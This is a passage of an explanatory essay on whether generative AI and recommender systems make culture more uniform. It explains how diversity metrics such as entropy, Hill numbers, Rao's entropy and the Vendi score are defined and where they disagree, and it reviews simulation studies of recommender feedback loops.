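# Will generative AI homogenize culture, and how could we measure it?

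## What it would mean for culture to become more uniform

Cultural homogenization is the growing resemblance among a population's songs, stories, images and ways of speaking. Writers have blamed it on printing, broadcasting and global trade. In the 2020s the debate has turned to generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, music or video on request. Recommender systems, a separate kind of program, select which of those works people see and hear. Whether the two together make culture more uniform is a factual question, but answering it requires a definition of "more uniform". There are several reasonable definitions, and culture can become more uniform by one but not by another.

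### Alike in what, among whom, compared with what

Homogenization here means that works, or people's choices of works, differ less from one another than they do in a stated baseline.

Anyone who claims that culture is becoming more uniform has to say which feature of the works they mean. Rios-Sialer (2026) points out in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that a language model can use a broad vocabulary and still convey much the same meaning every time. Conversely, Zhivar Sourati, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that AI writing tools made styles more similar without changing the overall meaning, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A researcher who looked only at the meaning of those texts would have mostly missed the change.

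Whether culture has become more uniform also depends on which population is measured. If every teenager in Naples takes up the same local style of rap, Naples becomes more uniform, but Italy may well become more varied.

The hardest part of judging whether AI makes culture more uniform is establishing how uniform human answers already are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 AI models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so the result shows a loss of variety only if people would choose a river less often than the models did. The loss would be large if one person in five chose it, and there would be none if four in five did. Nobody knows how many would, because the study that made the time metaphor famous collected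 no human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online workers, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and left the results out.

A similarity score has no meaning without a baseline, which is the similarity we would expect if no homogenization were present. Statisticians call this a null distribution. Possible baselines include work by the same writers before they used AI, work by comparable writers who never used it, and work from an earlier decade. Each answers a different question. Whichever baseline is used, the result depends on how well the chosen human and AI texts represent human and AI writing in general, as Trott cautions in *Language models and language change*.

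### Making, showing and consuming

Culture can become more uniform at different stages. Creators may make works that are more alike. Shops, radio stations, playlists and feeds may show people a narrower range than creators made. People may then choose a narrower range than they were shown.

A finding about one of these points does not carry over to the others, because each can easily change without the others. A music catalogue can grow more varied every year while the front page of the app shows everyone the same two hundred songs. The front page can also offer a wide range of music while listeners stick to what they know. A test in which a chatbot returns fifty river metaphors covers only the early part of making, before a writer has thrown forty-nine of them away.

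*The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) treats creation, transmission and selection as the fundamentals of cultural evolution, and describes a feedback loop in which AI may come to mediate all three. People draw on what they read and hear in their own work, and that work becomes training data for later models. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that ranking algorithms may keep reinforcing the same cultural traits through such feedback. Both works leave the outcome open. According to *The dynamics of cultural systems*, language models could preserve present-day norms and biases by reproducing them around the world, but they could also produce new combinations that lead to substantial innovation.

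### One listener, many listeners, everyone together

Ecologists distinguish the variety of species on one island (alpha diversity), the difference between islands (beta diversity) and the variety across the whole archipelago (gamma diversity). Cultural diversity can be divided the same way. Within-person diversity is how varied one person's listening or output is. Between-person difference is how much people differ from one another. Pooled diversity is how varied everyone's listening or output is when combined.

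Suppose Ana plays only fado and Ben plays only metal. A recommender system then introduces each to the other's music, until both play half fado and half metal. Within-person diversity has risen and between-person difference has fallen to zero, while the pool of all the music they play is still half fado and half metal.

Suppose ten people each listen to a different genre of music, and a service leads them all to the same mix of three of those genres. Each person now hears three times as many genres as before and would truthfully say that the service broadened their taste, but the other seven genres have lost their only listeners.

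Creating with AI seems to help individuals while making their work more alike. According to a summary by USC Dornsife, where some of this research takes place, individuals who use language models often generate more ideas, in more detail, but groups using them produce fewer and less creative ideas than groups who work together without AI. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) defines homogenization as reduced diversity of meanings across users "even when individual creativity improves". It pooled 19 studies and found a small effect in that direction. An editor may therefore find a pile of submissions monotonous even though each writer honestly reports that AI made them more creative.

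The split applies to models as well as to people. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the variety within each model's answers, the differences between models, and the variety in the full pool. When they reworded the request, for example by telling the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, variety rose within models and in the pool. The gain between models was weaker, and one of their three measures showed none. Anyone who reports that diversity rose or fell should therefore say which kind they mean.

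### Recommenders, embeddings and language models

A recommender system is software that selects or orders items for a user, usually from past behaviour. *Temperature Zero for Culture* (Leek, 2026) describes the basic mechanism, in which the system predicts what people want, shows them more of it, records what they pick, and updates its predictions. The picks depend partly on what the system showed, so it learns from behaviour it helped to produce, and an item with an early lead can keep it just because people saw it. Leek claims that more personalisation has produced more sameness. The ten listeners above show how this could be true, since recommendations tailored to each person can still lead everyone to the same items.

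Software can predict that someone who likes one song will like another by comparing the songs' embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, that places a song, text or image in a space where similar items lie close together. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 meaning the same direction. Researchers use these tools to measure homogenization, but much of a high score can come from two texts being on the same topic. In the data of Schaeffer and colleagues, answers to unrelated requests had a median similarity of about 0.11, while answers to the same request scored about 0.70 even when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

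A large language model is a program that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write, the program picks a token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, adds it to the text, and repeats, so the same request can produce different answers. After this initial training, developers call the program a base model. It continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training, which includes further training on example instructions and on people's ratings of answers, turns it into a helpful assistant, the only version most people use.

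*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) points to two sources of sameness. One is training text that over-represents dominant languages and cultures, and the other is prediction itself, which it says favours probable continuations and smooths over outliers. Prediction need not have this effect, because a perfect predictor that drew each continuation in proportion to its real frequency would write rare things as often as people do. But Rios-Sialer notes that generative models generally fail to capture the full diversity of their training data, which researchers call mode collapse, and cites studies in which post-trained models show less conceptual diversity than their base models.

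Even if the predictor were perfect, novelists in Lagos and Lima who relied on it would draw from the same worldwide mixture of writing. That mixture could stay as varied as ever while the difference between writing from Lagos and writing from Lima disappeared.

### Why music streaming is the precedent

For over a decade, algorithms on streaming services have chosen much of what people hear. The services log what each account played, when, and often how the song came up. These logs are a much better record than any we have of novel reading, and they let researchers follow one listener for years. Researchers can compare organic listening, where users choose songs by search or from their own playlists, with programmed listening, where an algorithm or a curated playlist chooses. With a company's help, they can also change the recommendations for randomly chosen listeners and measure the effect.

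Recommender systems are an imperfect precedent for generative AI. A recommender redistributes attention among works that already exist, so a song it buries is still in the catalogue, and a better recommender could bring it back. A generator also makes works. When a songwriter accepts a chatbot's suggestion, the verse they would otherwise have written is never made. Listening data can show directly which songs are neglected, but to estimate what was never made, researchers have to compare creators who use AI with creators who do not.

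The other difference is that a few models now serve very many creators. A streaming service also has millions of users, but it computes a separate list for each from that person's history. Two strangers who type the same request into the same chatbot, with no personal history attached, get two draws from the same distribution. Switching to a rival product may not help much if the rivals resemble one another, which has to be tested. The effect also depends on how much of the work creators hand over. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes using AI to complement one's own effort from using it as a substitute. It uses the term "cultural collapse" for a process in which reliance on AI content reduces human variation and innovation and slows the build-up of culture over generations.

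### When uniformity is a loss

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) sorts the uses of language models by whether variation helps or hurts. For factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, departures from the right answer are errors. For safety, a model should refuse dangerous requests consistently, however the user words them. In creative writing and brainstorming, users want variation. When models depict social groups and cultures, converging on a default erases people or reduces them to stereotypes.

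A single request can fall under several of these headings. Dhingra's example is a person who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The answer should agree with established medicine on drug interactions and never suggest a dangerous dose, but it should also offer a range of treatments. Variation can also be harmless at one level and harmful at another. For example, two programs may look quite different, but both must compute the right result.

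A fall in variety is not in itself a loss, even in the arts. People like to know the same songs, and there is value in a hit that strangers can sing together. The argument that a fall is a loss depends on what disappears. Rios-Sialer argues that unusual knowledge contributes to innovation, that rare cases often have outsized consequences, and that much of what looks rare in the data is rare because society excluded the people who made it. On this view, minorities lose first, and everyone else misses what they would have learned from them.

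The direction of convergence matters as well as the amount. Indian and American writers could become more alike because both groups change or because one adopts the other's style. *AI与人* (Liu Xia 刘霞, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* based on a feature in *Nature*, describes an experiment with AI autocomplete in which writing became more alike within each country, and the Indian participants also began to sound more American. A single diversity score would measure the loss of variety but not which group had changed.

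### Where the disagreement lies

Sourati and colleagues argue that AI is making expression more uniform. They say that models reproduce an unrepresentative sample of human writing, a few commercial platforms spread it widely, and users absorb it into their own prose and reasoning, which then become training examples for later models. Even people who never use a chatbot may feel pressure to conform, Sourati told USC Dornsife, when many people around them speak and think in a certain way.

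Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, expects culture to resist becoming more uniform. Liu reports that he points to globalization, during which some large-scale counts, such as the number of languages, have fallen while new cultures kept emerging at small scale. Liu also connects this resilience with a desire to be distinctive and notes that more people now deliberately avoid words that sound like AI.

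Both views could be right about different things. Prose style could converge in office email while new scenes and slang form elsewhere. The number of languages is also falling, a serious loss that this small-scale novelty does not repair. Choosing between the views would require measurements at the right level, with a proper baseline, and Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that the published work supplies these. They examine a well-known 2025 paper by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, which described AI models as an "Artificial Hivemind". They conclude that its evidence does not establish the claim, but leave open whether the claim is true.

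That verdict concerns one paper about model outputs, so it does not refute studies of human writers or of listening records. Nor does it show that model outputs are varied. Some excess similarity remained under their stricter comparison, and the river still appeared in four out of five answers. Their broader complaint, which is harder to answer, is that no measure of similarity in meaning has passed validation against human judgment at the scale on which people now make claims about homogenization.

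## How diversity is measured, and why metrics disagree

There are dozens of formulas for diversity, and two of them can give opposite results for the same listening records or the same set of chatbot answers. This is usually because the formulas measure different properties that people call diversity, not because someone made a mistake.

### Variety, balance and disparity

Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, finds that "diversity" refers to the same three properties in ecology, economics and energy policy. Variety is how many kinds of thing there are, balance is how evenly the total is spread across them, and disparity is how different the kinds are from one another. All else being equal, increasing any of the three increases diversity.

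But two systems rarely differ in only one of variety, balance and disparity. Twenty species of beetle have more variety than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals, but Stirling counts the second group as more diverse. Disparity isn't enough on its own either, since an electricity system that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources may well be less diverse than one that draws equally on three similar sources. Stirling doubts that any single index could combine the three properties in a uniquely robust way, because people can reasonably disagree about how much weight to give each.

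Disparity also affects the other two properties, because you have to decide what counts as a kind before you can count kinds. Renewable energy could be one kind, or wind, solar, hydro, tidal and several others could each be their own. Rock music could also be one kind or many.

### Counting kinds

Shannon entropy is the most common starting point. If pᵢ is the share of plays that go to song (or genre) i, then

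H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy measures how uncertain we would be about which song a randomly drawn play belongs to. It is zero when all plays go to the same song, and it rises with both variety and balance.

The trouble is that entropy runs on a logarithmic scale. The ecologist Jost, in *Entropy and diversity*, gives the example of a community with eight equally common species, which has an entropy of 3 (using logarithms to base two), while one with sixteen has an entropy of 4. Almost anyone would call the second community twice as diverse. Jost compares treating entropy as diversity to putting the radius of a sphere into an equation that calls for its volume. Taking the exponential fixes this:

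D₁ = exp(H)

The effective number is the number of equally common kinds that would have the same entropy as the real, uneven mix. Jost's two communities have effective numbers of 8 and 16.

The effective number of order 2 is

D₂ = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

The sum in the denominator is the probability that two plays drawn at random are of the same song. Both formulas belong to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers, and the order sets how much rare kinds matter. Order 0 counts the kinds, order 1 weights each kind in proportion to its share, and higher orders depend increasingly on the most common kinds.

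The choice of order can reverse a ranking. Suppose a service has four songs, A, B, C and D. One listener gives A 70% of their plays and the other three songs 10% each, while another splits their plays evenly between A and B. At order 1, the first listener scores 2.56 and the second scores 2, so the first is more diverse. At order 2, the first listener's score falls to 1.92 while the second's stays at 2, so the second is more diverse. Low orders are therefore more useful for people concerned about rare music, because losing C and D lowers the first listener's score most at those orders.

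An effective number also doesn't show how answers are distributed. Among the chatbot metaphors for time described in the previous section, Schaeffer and colleagues found 617 answers that committed to a single comparison, with an effective number of 1.86. The river accounted for 85.1% of these answers, and the rest were scattered over many less common comparisons. Two comparisons with roughly half the answers each would have a similar effective number, which is why Schaeffer and colleagues read it together with the share of the most common answer.

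The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, measures how unequal the shares are:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |pᵢ − pⱼ| / 2n

Here n is the number of songs in the count. G is 0 when all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 when one song out of many takes everything. Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, endorses the argument that the coefficient is a perfect indicator of balance, but adds that it does not indicate variety. The two listeners above show the consequence. The one who favours A has a Gini coefficient of 0.45. The one who plays only A and B has a coefficient of 0 if we count only the songs they played, but 0.5 if we include C and D. So which of them looks more balanced depends on n, and a Gini coefficient means little unless its author states what went into the count. (The Gini–Simpson index, 1 − Σ pᵢ², is a different quantity that rises with diversity.)

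### Within, between and pooled

Effective numbers turn the split between within-person diversity, between-person difference and pooled diversity into simple arithmetic. As Jost shows for order 1,

pooled = within × between

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) uses a small example to show why it matters to separate within-person from between-person diversity. Four users each hear one item, and no two hear the same one. Each user's entropy is zero, so the within-person effective number is 1. The pool holds four equal shares, so its effective number is 4. The between-person factor is 4 divided by 1, or 4, which means the four listeners are completely distinct.

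Now a recommender leads all four listeners to hear A and B equally. Each person's listening becomes twice as diverse (the within-person number rises from 1 to 2), while the pool becomes half as diverse (the pooled number falls from 4 to 2). The between-person factor falls from 4 to 1 because all four now have the same listening mix. Someone could accurately cite these figures as evidence that diversity rose or that it fell, depending on which measure they chose.

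For listeners with equal weight, the between-person factor runs from 1, when they all hear the same mix, to the number of listeners, when no two share anything. Raw indices have no such fixed scale. Jost imagines 50 equally common bird species in Costa Rica and 50 different ones in Indonesia. A popular measure of similarity divides the average diversity within places by the pooled diversity. This gives 0.85 with raw Shannon entropy and 0.99 with the Gini–Simpson index, which would normally mean the two places are nearly identical, although they share no species. With effective numbers it gives 0.50, the lowest possible value for two places. The same error occurs in real data. For butterflies in the canopy and understory of a South American rainforest, the ratio was 0.95 with Gini–Simpson indices but 0.59 with effective numbers, which is close to complete separation.

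To get the within-person number, we have to average the listeners' entropies before taking the exponential. Suppose one person plays 100 songs equally and another plays only one of those songs. Averaging their entropies first gives a within-person number of 10. Averaging their effective numbers instead gives 50.5, which is too high, because their combined listening has an effective number of only about 19 and the average person's listening cannot be more diverse than everyone's combined.

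A listener who plays nothing causes another problem, because their entropy is zero, the same as that of someone who plays only one category. In a field experiment by Holtz and colleagues, personalised recommendations led more people to try podcasts, so average entropy rose across all users, but it fell among those who streamed at least one podcast. The second comparison is more informative about diversity, but it isn't a clean causal estimate because the recommendations also changed who was in the group.

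### When A and B are nearly the same song

All the formulas so far treat any two songs as equally different. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* that someone who alternates between two Beatles songs gets the same entropy and Gini coefficient as someone who alternates between a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

Suppose, then, that A and B have a similarity of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that no other two songs have anything in common. Rao's quadratic entropy takes this into account:

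Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity of songs i and j, in this case one minus their similarity, and Q is the average dissimilarity between two plays drawn at random. Once everyone hears A and B, two random plays are the same song half the time and differ by 0.1 otherwise, so Q is 0.05.

Q is hard to interpret on its own because it levels off as diversity grows. Ten equally common and completely dissimilar kinds give a Q of 0.90, and a hundred give 0.99. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) criticises average dissimilarity for this reason. Converting Q to 1/(1 − Q) gives an effective number that accounts for similarity. *How to partition diversity* (Reeve, Leinster and colleagues, 2014) provides versions of such numbers for diversity within groups, between groups and across all groups pooled.

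The recommender looks worse with this metric. The within-person number rises only from 1 to 1.05, whereas on the earlier count it doubled from 1 to 2. The pooled number falls from 2.76 to 1.05, and the between-person factor falls from 2.76 to 1. On the earlier count, each person gained a song while the group lost two. With this metric, the group loses most of its diversity and each person gains very little.

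Reeve and colleagues also score each part of a population for distinctiveness. Before the recommender is used, the listeners of C and D each score 4, while those of A and B score about 2.1 because A and B partly duplicate each other. A single average would not show that the most distinctive listeners are the ones whose songs disappear.

Anderson and colleagues use a different formula, the generalist-specialist score or GS-score. Each song j has an embedding sⱼ, and wⱼ is the number of times the listener played it. The listener's centre is the average of the embeddings, weighted by plays:

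μ = Σ wⱼ sⱼ / Σ wⱼ

The GS-score is the weighted average cosine similarity between the songs and that centre:

GS = Σ wⱼ cos(sⱼ, μ) / Σ wⱼ

A high GS-score means narrow listening. Someone who plays only one song scores 1. Someone who splits their plays equally between two songs scores 0.71 if the songs are unrelated and 0.97 if their similarity is 0.9. When all song embeddings have the same length, the GS-score equals the square root of 1 − Q, so the two formulas always rank listeners the same way. The GS-score is calculated separately for each listener, so four people who each play only one song all score 1, whether they play the same song or four different ones.

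On Spotify, the GS-score had a correlation of −0.77 with entropy over genres and −0.60 with a Gini coefficient over genres. The negative correlation with entropy is expected, since a high GS-score means low diversity. The negative correlation with the Gini suggests a version in which higher means more even, because the ordinary coefficient should rise with the GS-score. Anderson and colleagues conclude that their results would probably be qualitatively similar with the other metrics. This is plausible for large patterns, but entropy leaves about 40% of the variation between listeners unexplained and the Gini leaves 64%, so the metrics could easily disagree about a particular listener or a small change over time.

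The Vendi score takes another route to an effective number. Friedman and Dieng put the similarities between all n items into a square grid, divide by n, and compute the grid's eigenvalues λᵢ. These are never negative and always add up to one, so they can play the role of shares:

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Each eigenvalue is roughly the share of the collection that lies along one independent direction of variation. A collection of n items has a Vendi Score of n if the items are entirely unlike and 1 if they are identical. For the listeners who hear only A and B, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, and the score is 1.22. The score rises when items differ in several unrelated ways, such as shape and colour, a pattern that average dissimilarity can miss. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to the other orders of Hill number, so its users again have to choose how much rare items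 should count.

The table shows each metric for the four users' pooled listening, before and after the recommender leads them all to A and B.

| Metric | What it depends on | A and B unrelated | A and B 0.9 similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number, order 1 or 2 | Variety, balance | 4 → 2 | 4 → 2 |
| Gini coefficient, all four songs counted | Balance | 0 → 0.50 | 0 → 0.50 |
| Rao's quadratic entropy, Q | Variety, balance, disparity | 0.75 → 0.50 | 0.64 → 0.05 |
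| Similarity-aware effective number, 1/(1 − Q) | Variety, balance, disparity | 4 → 2 | 2.76 → 1.05 |
| GS-score (higher is narrower) | Variety, balance, disparity | 0.50 → 0.71 | 0.60 → 0.97 |
| Vendi score | Variety, balance, disparity | 4 → 2 | 3.12 → 1.22 |

### Where similarity-aware metrics go wrong

*Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) shows that the metrics in the lower rows of that table also have faults. It proposes three requirements for a metric: the score should rise when items move farther apart, rise when something new replaces a duplicate, and not jump when distances change slightly. None of the existing metrics it reviews meets all three. The paper constructs two that do, but both take far too long to compute to be practical.

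Their counterexample shows how average distance can mislead studies of homogenization. Take 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. If the points are spread over the whole square, the average distance between them is 0.71. If four points sit at each corner, it is 0.91, the highest value possible. So a musical culture that had collapsed into four groups of near-identical pieces could score higher than one whose pieces were spread across the whole range between those groups. Rao's quadratic entropy (Q) has the same weakness, and so does the GS-score, because it is closely related to Q.

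The Vendi score can fall when items become more different. Mironov and Prokhorenkova placed three points on a circle and moved one further from the other two, and the score fell from 1.941 to 1.916. This can happen because cosine similarity can be negative. Two items that point in exactly opposite directions lie along a single line, so the Vendi score counts them as one kind, as it would duplicates.

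Any metric that compares items only in pairs will miss some differences between groups. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) compares two groups of three industries, in which every industry employs three occupations. In the first group, all three industries share the same occupation. In the second, each pair shares a different one. Every pair is equally similar in both groups, so Rao's metric gives them the same score, even though the first group employs seven occupations in all and the second only six. The equivalent for songs would be three tracks that all use the same drum loop and three tracks in which each pair shares a different element.

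Metrics can also disagree because one measures how far apart items are and another measures in how many directions they differ. Schaeffer and colleagues asked chatbots for metaphors on twelve topics. "Time" was the least diverse topic by Rao's metric, applied within each model, but among the most diverse by effective rank, a relative of the Vendi score that counts directions of variation around the average answer. Both results are correct because the answers clustered around the metaphor of time as a river, while the small differences among them went in many directions. Closeness seems more relevant to a claim that ideas are converging, and Schaeffer and colleagues ranked the topics by it.

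### What a score inherits from its inputs

Each formula takes shares or similarities as given, and a large part of any result is settled before anyone applies it.

Calculating shares requires sorting items into labeled categories. Holtz and colleagues used thirteen podcast categories, such as "Comedy" and "True Crime", and divided each stream evenly among a podcast's labels when it had several. With labels like these, someone who plays ten very different comedy shows has a diversity score of zero. Changing the labels also changes the score. Jost notes that if we split every species into two equal groups, such as males and females, and count each group as a species, the effective number of species doubles. Similarly, a streaming service that split every genre in half could report twice as much diversity even if everyone played the same songs as before. Any study that tracks genre diversity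 over many years therefore needs to keep its list of genres fixed.

Embeddings avoid fixed labels, but they depend on their training data. Spotify's researchers trained theirs on more than 850 million playlists, most of them made by users. They used word2vec, a method designed for language, treating playlists as documents and songs as words. The program learns to predict a song from its neighbours in the playlist, and represents each song as a list of 40 numbers. Songs are close together if people put them in the same playlists.

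These embeddings encode which songs people listen to together, not how the music sounds. Two songs with the same chords and tempo can be far apart because they belong to different scenes, while a Christmas playlist can place a crooner and a punk band close together. Measuring diversity this way can also be circular, because a recommender that picks songs close together in such a space will produce listening that looks narrow in that space, however varied it sounds. Because Spotify retrains the embedding every day, the distance between two songs can change even if a listener's habits do not. For their main dataset, Anderson and colleagues used the embedding from a single day.

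Audio features, such as tempo, loudness and timbre, come from the recording and don't depend on the audience, so they can miss how listeners relate one song to another. A parody can be nearly identical to its target by these features, and a cover version can be far from the original. If songs A and B from the earlier example have a similarity of 0.9 in sound, but only 0.2 in a playlist embedding because different crowds play them, then a listener who hears both has a similarity-aware effective number of 1.05 by sound and 1.67 by the embedding.

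A common measure of variety in wording divides the number of distinct words or phrases in a text by the total number. This ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, because writers repeat themselves, so a wordy chatbot can look less varied than a terse one just because its answers are longer. Researchers can check whether length explains a difference in diversity. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests, the median length of the answers ranged from 0.74 to 3.01 times the original, but the wording that raised diversity the most produced the shortest answers, so length did not explain the gain.

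The distinction between wording and content also applies to stories. Dhingra cites research in which language models varied the words but kept reusing the same plot elements.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested how much these choices matter. They built sets of five collections, each with 10,000 items. Within a set, only one property (variety, balance or disparity) increased from one collection to the next. They then checked whether each of 21 metrics put the five collections in the right order. Six metrics did so almost perfectly for all three properties on simulated points, but none did on sentences from Wikipedia. Disparity was the hardest property to get right, and no metric responded to one property alone, so we cannot tell from a change in a score which of the three has changed.

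Average pairwise distance, the most widely used of the 21 metrics, did about half as well on real sentences as on simulated points, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. Graph entropy, which first links the texts into a network, performed best overall, followed by the Vendi score among the metrics they recommend for general use. But the results depended on the embedding model. Average distance was weak on both variety and balance with one model, reasonable on both with another, and strong on balance but weak on variety with a third. The test covered single sentences from English Wikipedia, so we can't conclude from it which metric is best for novels or songs. Still, the results make it hard to trust a finding based on one metric and one embedding model.

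### Whether the scores match human judgement

A metric could pass all of these tests and still have little to do with what readers or listeners would call varied. The obvious check is to ask them, but Su and colleagues say that judging the diversity of a set of texts is costly and only feasible for small sets, and that other things, such as how good the texts are, can sway people's judgements.

The best-known study of diversity metrics for text is by Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant, from 2021. By Schaeffer and colleagues' account, cosine similarity between sentence embeddings was the best automatic measure of diversity in content, but it still did worse than human raters. All the metrics based on neural networks also did worse on texts chosen so that differences in form gave no clue to differences in content, which suggests they had partly been measuring wording rather than meaning.

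A more recent project trained a classifier on human-written answers to recognise when two answers are effectively the same. It scored 0.81 on new pairs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which makes it useful but far from a replacement for human readers. Language models are a cheap alternative, but Schaeffer and colleagues object that they give higher ratings to text that resembles their own, and that their ratings change with the wording of the instructions.

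In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, a geometric measure of diversity rose much more than a count of ideas. Adding a request to write as a poet raised the pooled effective rank of the answers by 175%, which on its own would suggest that diversity had nearly tripled. But the effective number of distinct ideas, as labelled by a language model, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily have been chance. Both figures are uncertain because the labelling model could not classify many of the poetic answers.

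For music, Anderson and colleagues support the GS-score partly by showing that it is stable. Listeners' scores in one month had a correlation of 0.72 with their scores in the next, and of 0.56 with their scores a year later. This is good evidence that the score captures something lasting about a person, but a stable score could still measure something other than musical breadth. To test this, researchers would have to ask people to listen to pairs of collections and say which is more varied.

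### Shared exposure

*Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content* (Ferraro et al., 2022) proposes commonality, a metric for the shared experience that can come with low diversity. It measures how well recommendations familiarize a whole population with chosen categories of culture. The metric draws on the ideals of public service broadcasting, which tries to reach everyone and give citizens some shared experience of work from outside the mainstream.

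The metric estimates the probability that each user will become familiar with a given category through their recommendations, then multiplies these probabilities together. If even one user never encounters the category, the score is zero, even when the average probability is high.

In the example with four users, suppose a person is familiar with a song if they have heard it. At the start, only one person has heard A, so A's commonality is 0. Once the recommender has led everyone to A and B, A's commonality is 1, the maximum, and the between-person factor is at its minimum. Commonality and diversity can both be high, however, because commonality is scored for a category, which can contain many works. If A, B, C and D are all fado songs, fado already had a commonality of 1 at the start, when no two people had heard the same song.

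## What theory and simulation predict

Models of homogenization show which assumptions lead to uniformity, and therefore what researchers would have to measure. They can't establish whether culture is becoming more uniform, because modelers choose the assumptions.

### Long tails and superstars

A record shop stocks mostly hits because shelf space costs money. An online store can list nearly everything, and its search and recommendations make obscure works easier to find. Chris Anderson's long-tail argument, made in 2006, was that demand would therefore spread from hits to niches.

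The superstar argument also starts from cheap distribution but leads to the opposite conclusion. If a recording costs nothing to copy, a singer whom most listeners slightly prefer can serve all of them, so a small difference in appeal becomes a huge difference in sales. Niche singers could sell more than before and still lose market share.

Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, add a rule for how software decides what to recommend, which neither earlier argument includes. Their simplest model has two products, white and black, and a group of similar customers who each buy one in turn. Without a recommendation, a customer buys white with probability p. The software recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and the customer follows the recommendation with probability r. The next customer therefore buys white with probability p(1 − r) + r when white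 leads, and p(1 − r) when black leads.

If p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, white would settle at 70% of sales without recommendations. With recommendations, white ends up with 85% of sales in 73% of runs. In the other 27%, black gains an early lead by chance and ends up with 65%, although most customers would have chosen white. The winner's share averages about 80% across all runs.

Fleder and Hosanagar then simulated 50 customers and 50 products. At first, customers know mainly the mainstream products and a few that suit their own taste. A recommendation makes a customer permanently aware of a product and temporarily more likely to buy it. The basic recommender suggests whatever is most popular among similar customers. Another version gives less weight to products that are popular overall, as the industry does to encourage exploration.

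| | No recommendations | Basic recommender | Recommender that marks down hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of total sales | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Products each customer knows | 5.98 | 6.33 | 6.79 |
| Different products each customer buys | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.83 |

This paper is best known for finding that each person's purchases can become more varied while total sales concentrate on fewer products. In its results, that happens only with the recommender that gives popular products less weight. With the basic recommender, people know about more products but buy fewer different ones, so they could easily feel that their horizons had widened.

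The effect of a recommender also depends heavily on what it replaces. A list of the five best-sellers gave a Gini of 0.85, higher than either recommender did. Recommendations would therefore spread sales more evenly in a shop that used them to replace a best-seller list, but concentrate sales in a shop that had no list. The simulation also holds the catalogue fixed, so it leaves out any new niche works that people make because they can now reach an audience online.

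To test the model on a streaming service, researchers need to measure how many artists each listener plays and how unequally total plays are distributed across artists, with and without recommendations. If recommendations made total plays more equal on a service that had no charts or best-seller lists before, the model would be wrong about that service.

### Systems that learn from their own influence

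In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated recommender systems in communities of 100 users over 1,000 rounds, adding ten new items each round. Users weighed how much they expected to enjoy an item against its place in the list. To choose the tenth item over the first, they had to expect to enjoy it more than six times as much. The system then retrained on these choices without accounting for the effect of its own list.

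Users' choices become more alike with each cycle, even though their tastes never change. The users who benefit least from the system also tend to be those whose choices homogenize most.

If this is right, the histories of people who use recommendations should overlap more after each retraining, and that overlap should grow faster than it does among similar people who don't use them. Equal growth in both groups would be evidence against this explanation.

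*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates a loop of this kind using real records from 366 listeners on the music service Last.fm and 1,021 Amazon shoppers. The researchers simulated two years with eight regularly retrained recommenders and varied how often people followed the recommendations, from never to always. At the end of the two years, Last.fm listeners who followed more recommendations spread their plays more evenly across artists than those who followed fewer. But individual listening became less even over time at every rate of adoption. The researchers conclude that the gain in individual diversity is illusory and that the feedback loop erodes individual diversity.

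The simulation doesn't fully support that conclusion. The adoption rates included zero, at which nobody follows a recommendation, so recommendations can't fully explain the decline. When simulated listeners choose for themselves, 80% of their options are items that are popular overall or that they have played often before, which could narrow their listening even without recommendations. To isolate the recommender's effect, we would have to compare the rate of decline with and without recommendations.

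The measure is also narrow. It is a Gini coefficient over only the artists a person has already played, so it can improve without the person discovering any new ones. This happened on Last.fm with one of the recommenders, as people redistributed their plays among familiar artists.

The effects on the whole population differed so much between the shopping and music data that a result about one is weak evidence about the other. On Amazon, the Gini coefficient of total purchases under one recommender was 0.71 when nobody followed it and 0.95 when everyone did, and three recommenders more than doubled the overlap between shoppers' purchases. On Last.fm, the overlap between listeners' choices rose by 15% at most, and one recommender slightly reduced it.

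### One judge for every gatekeeper

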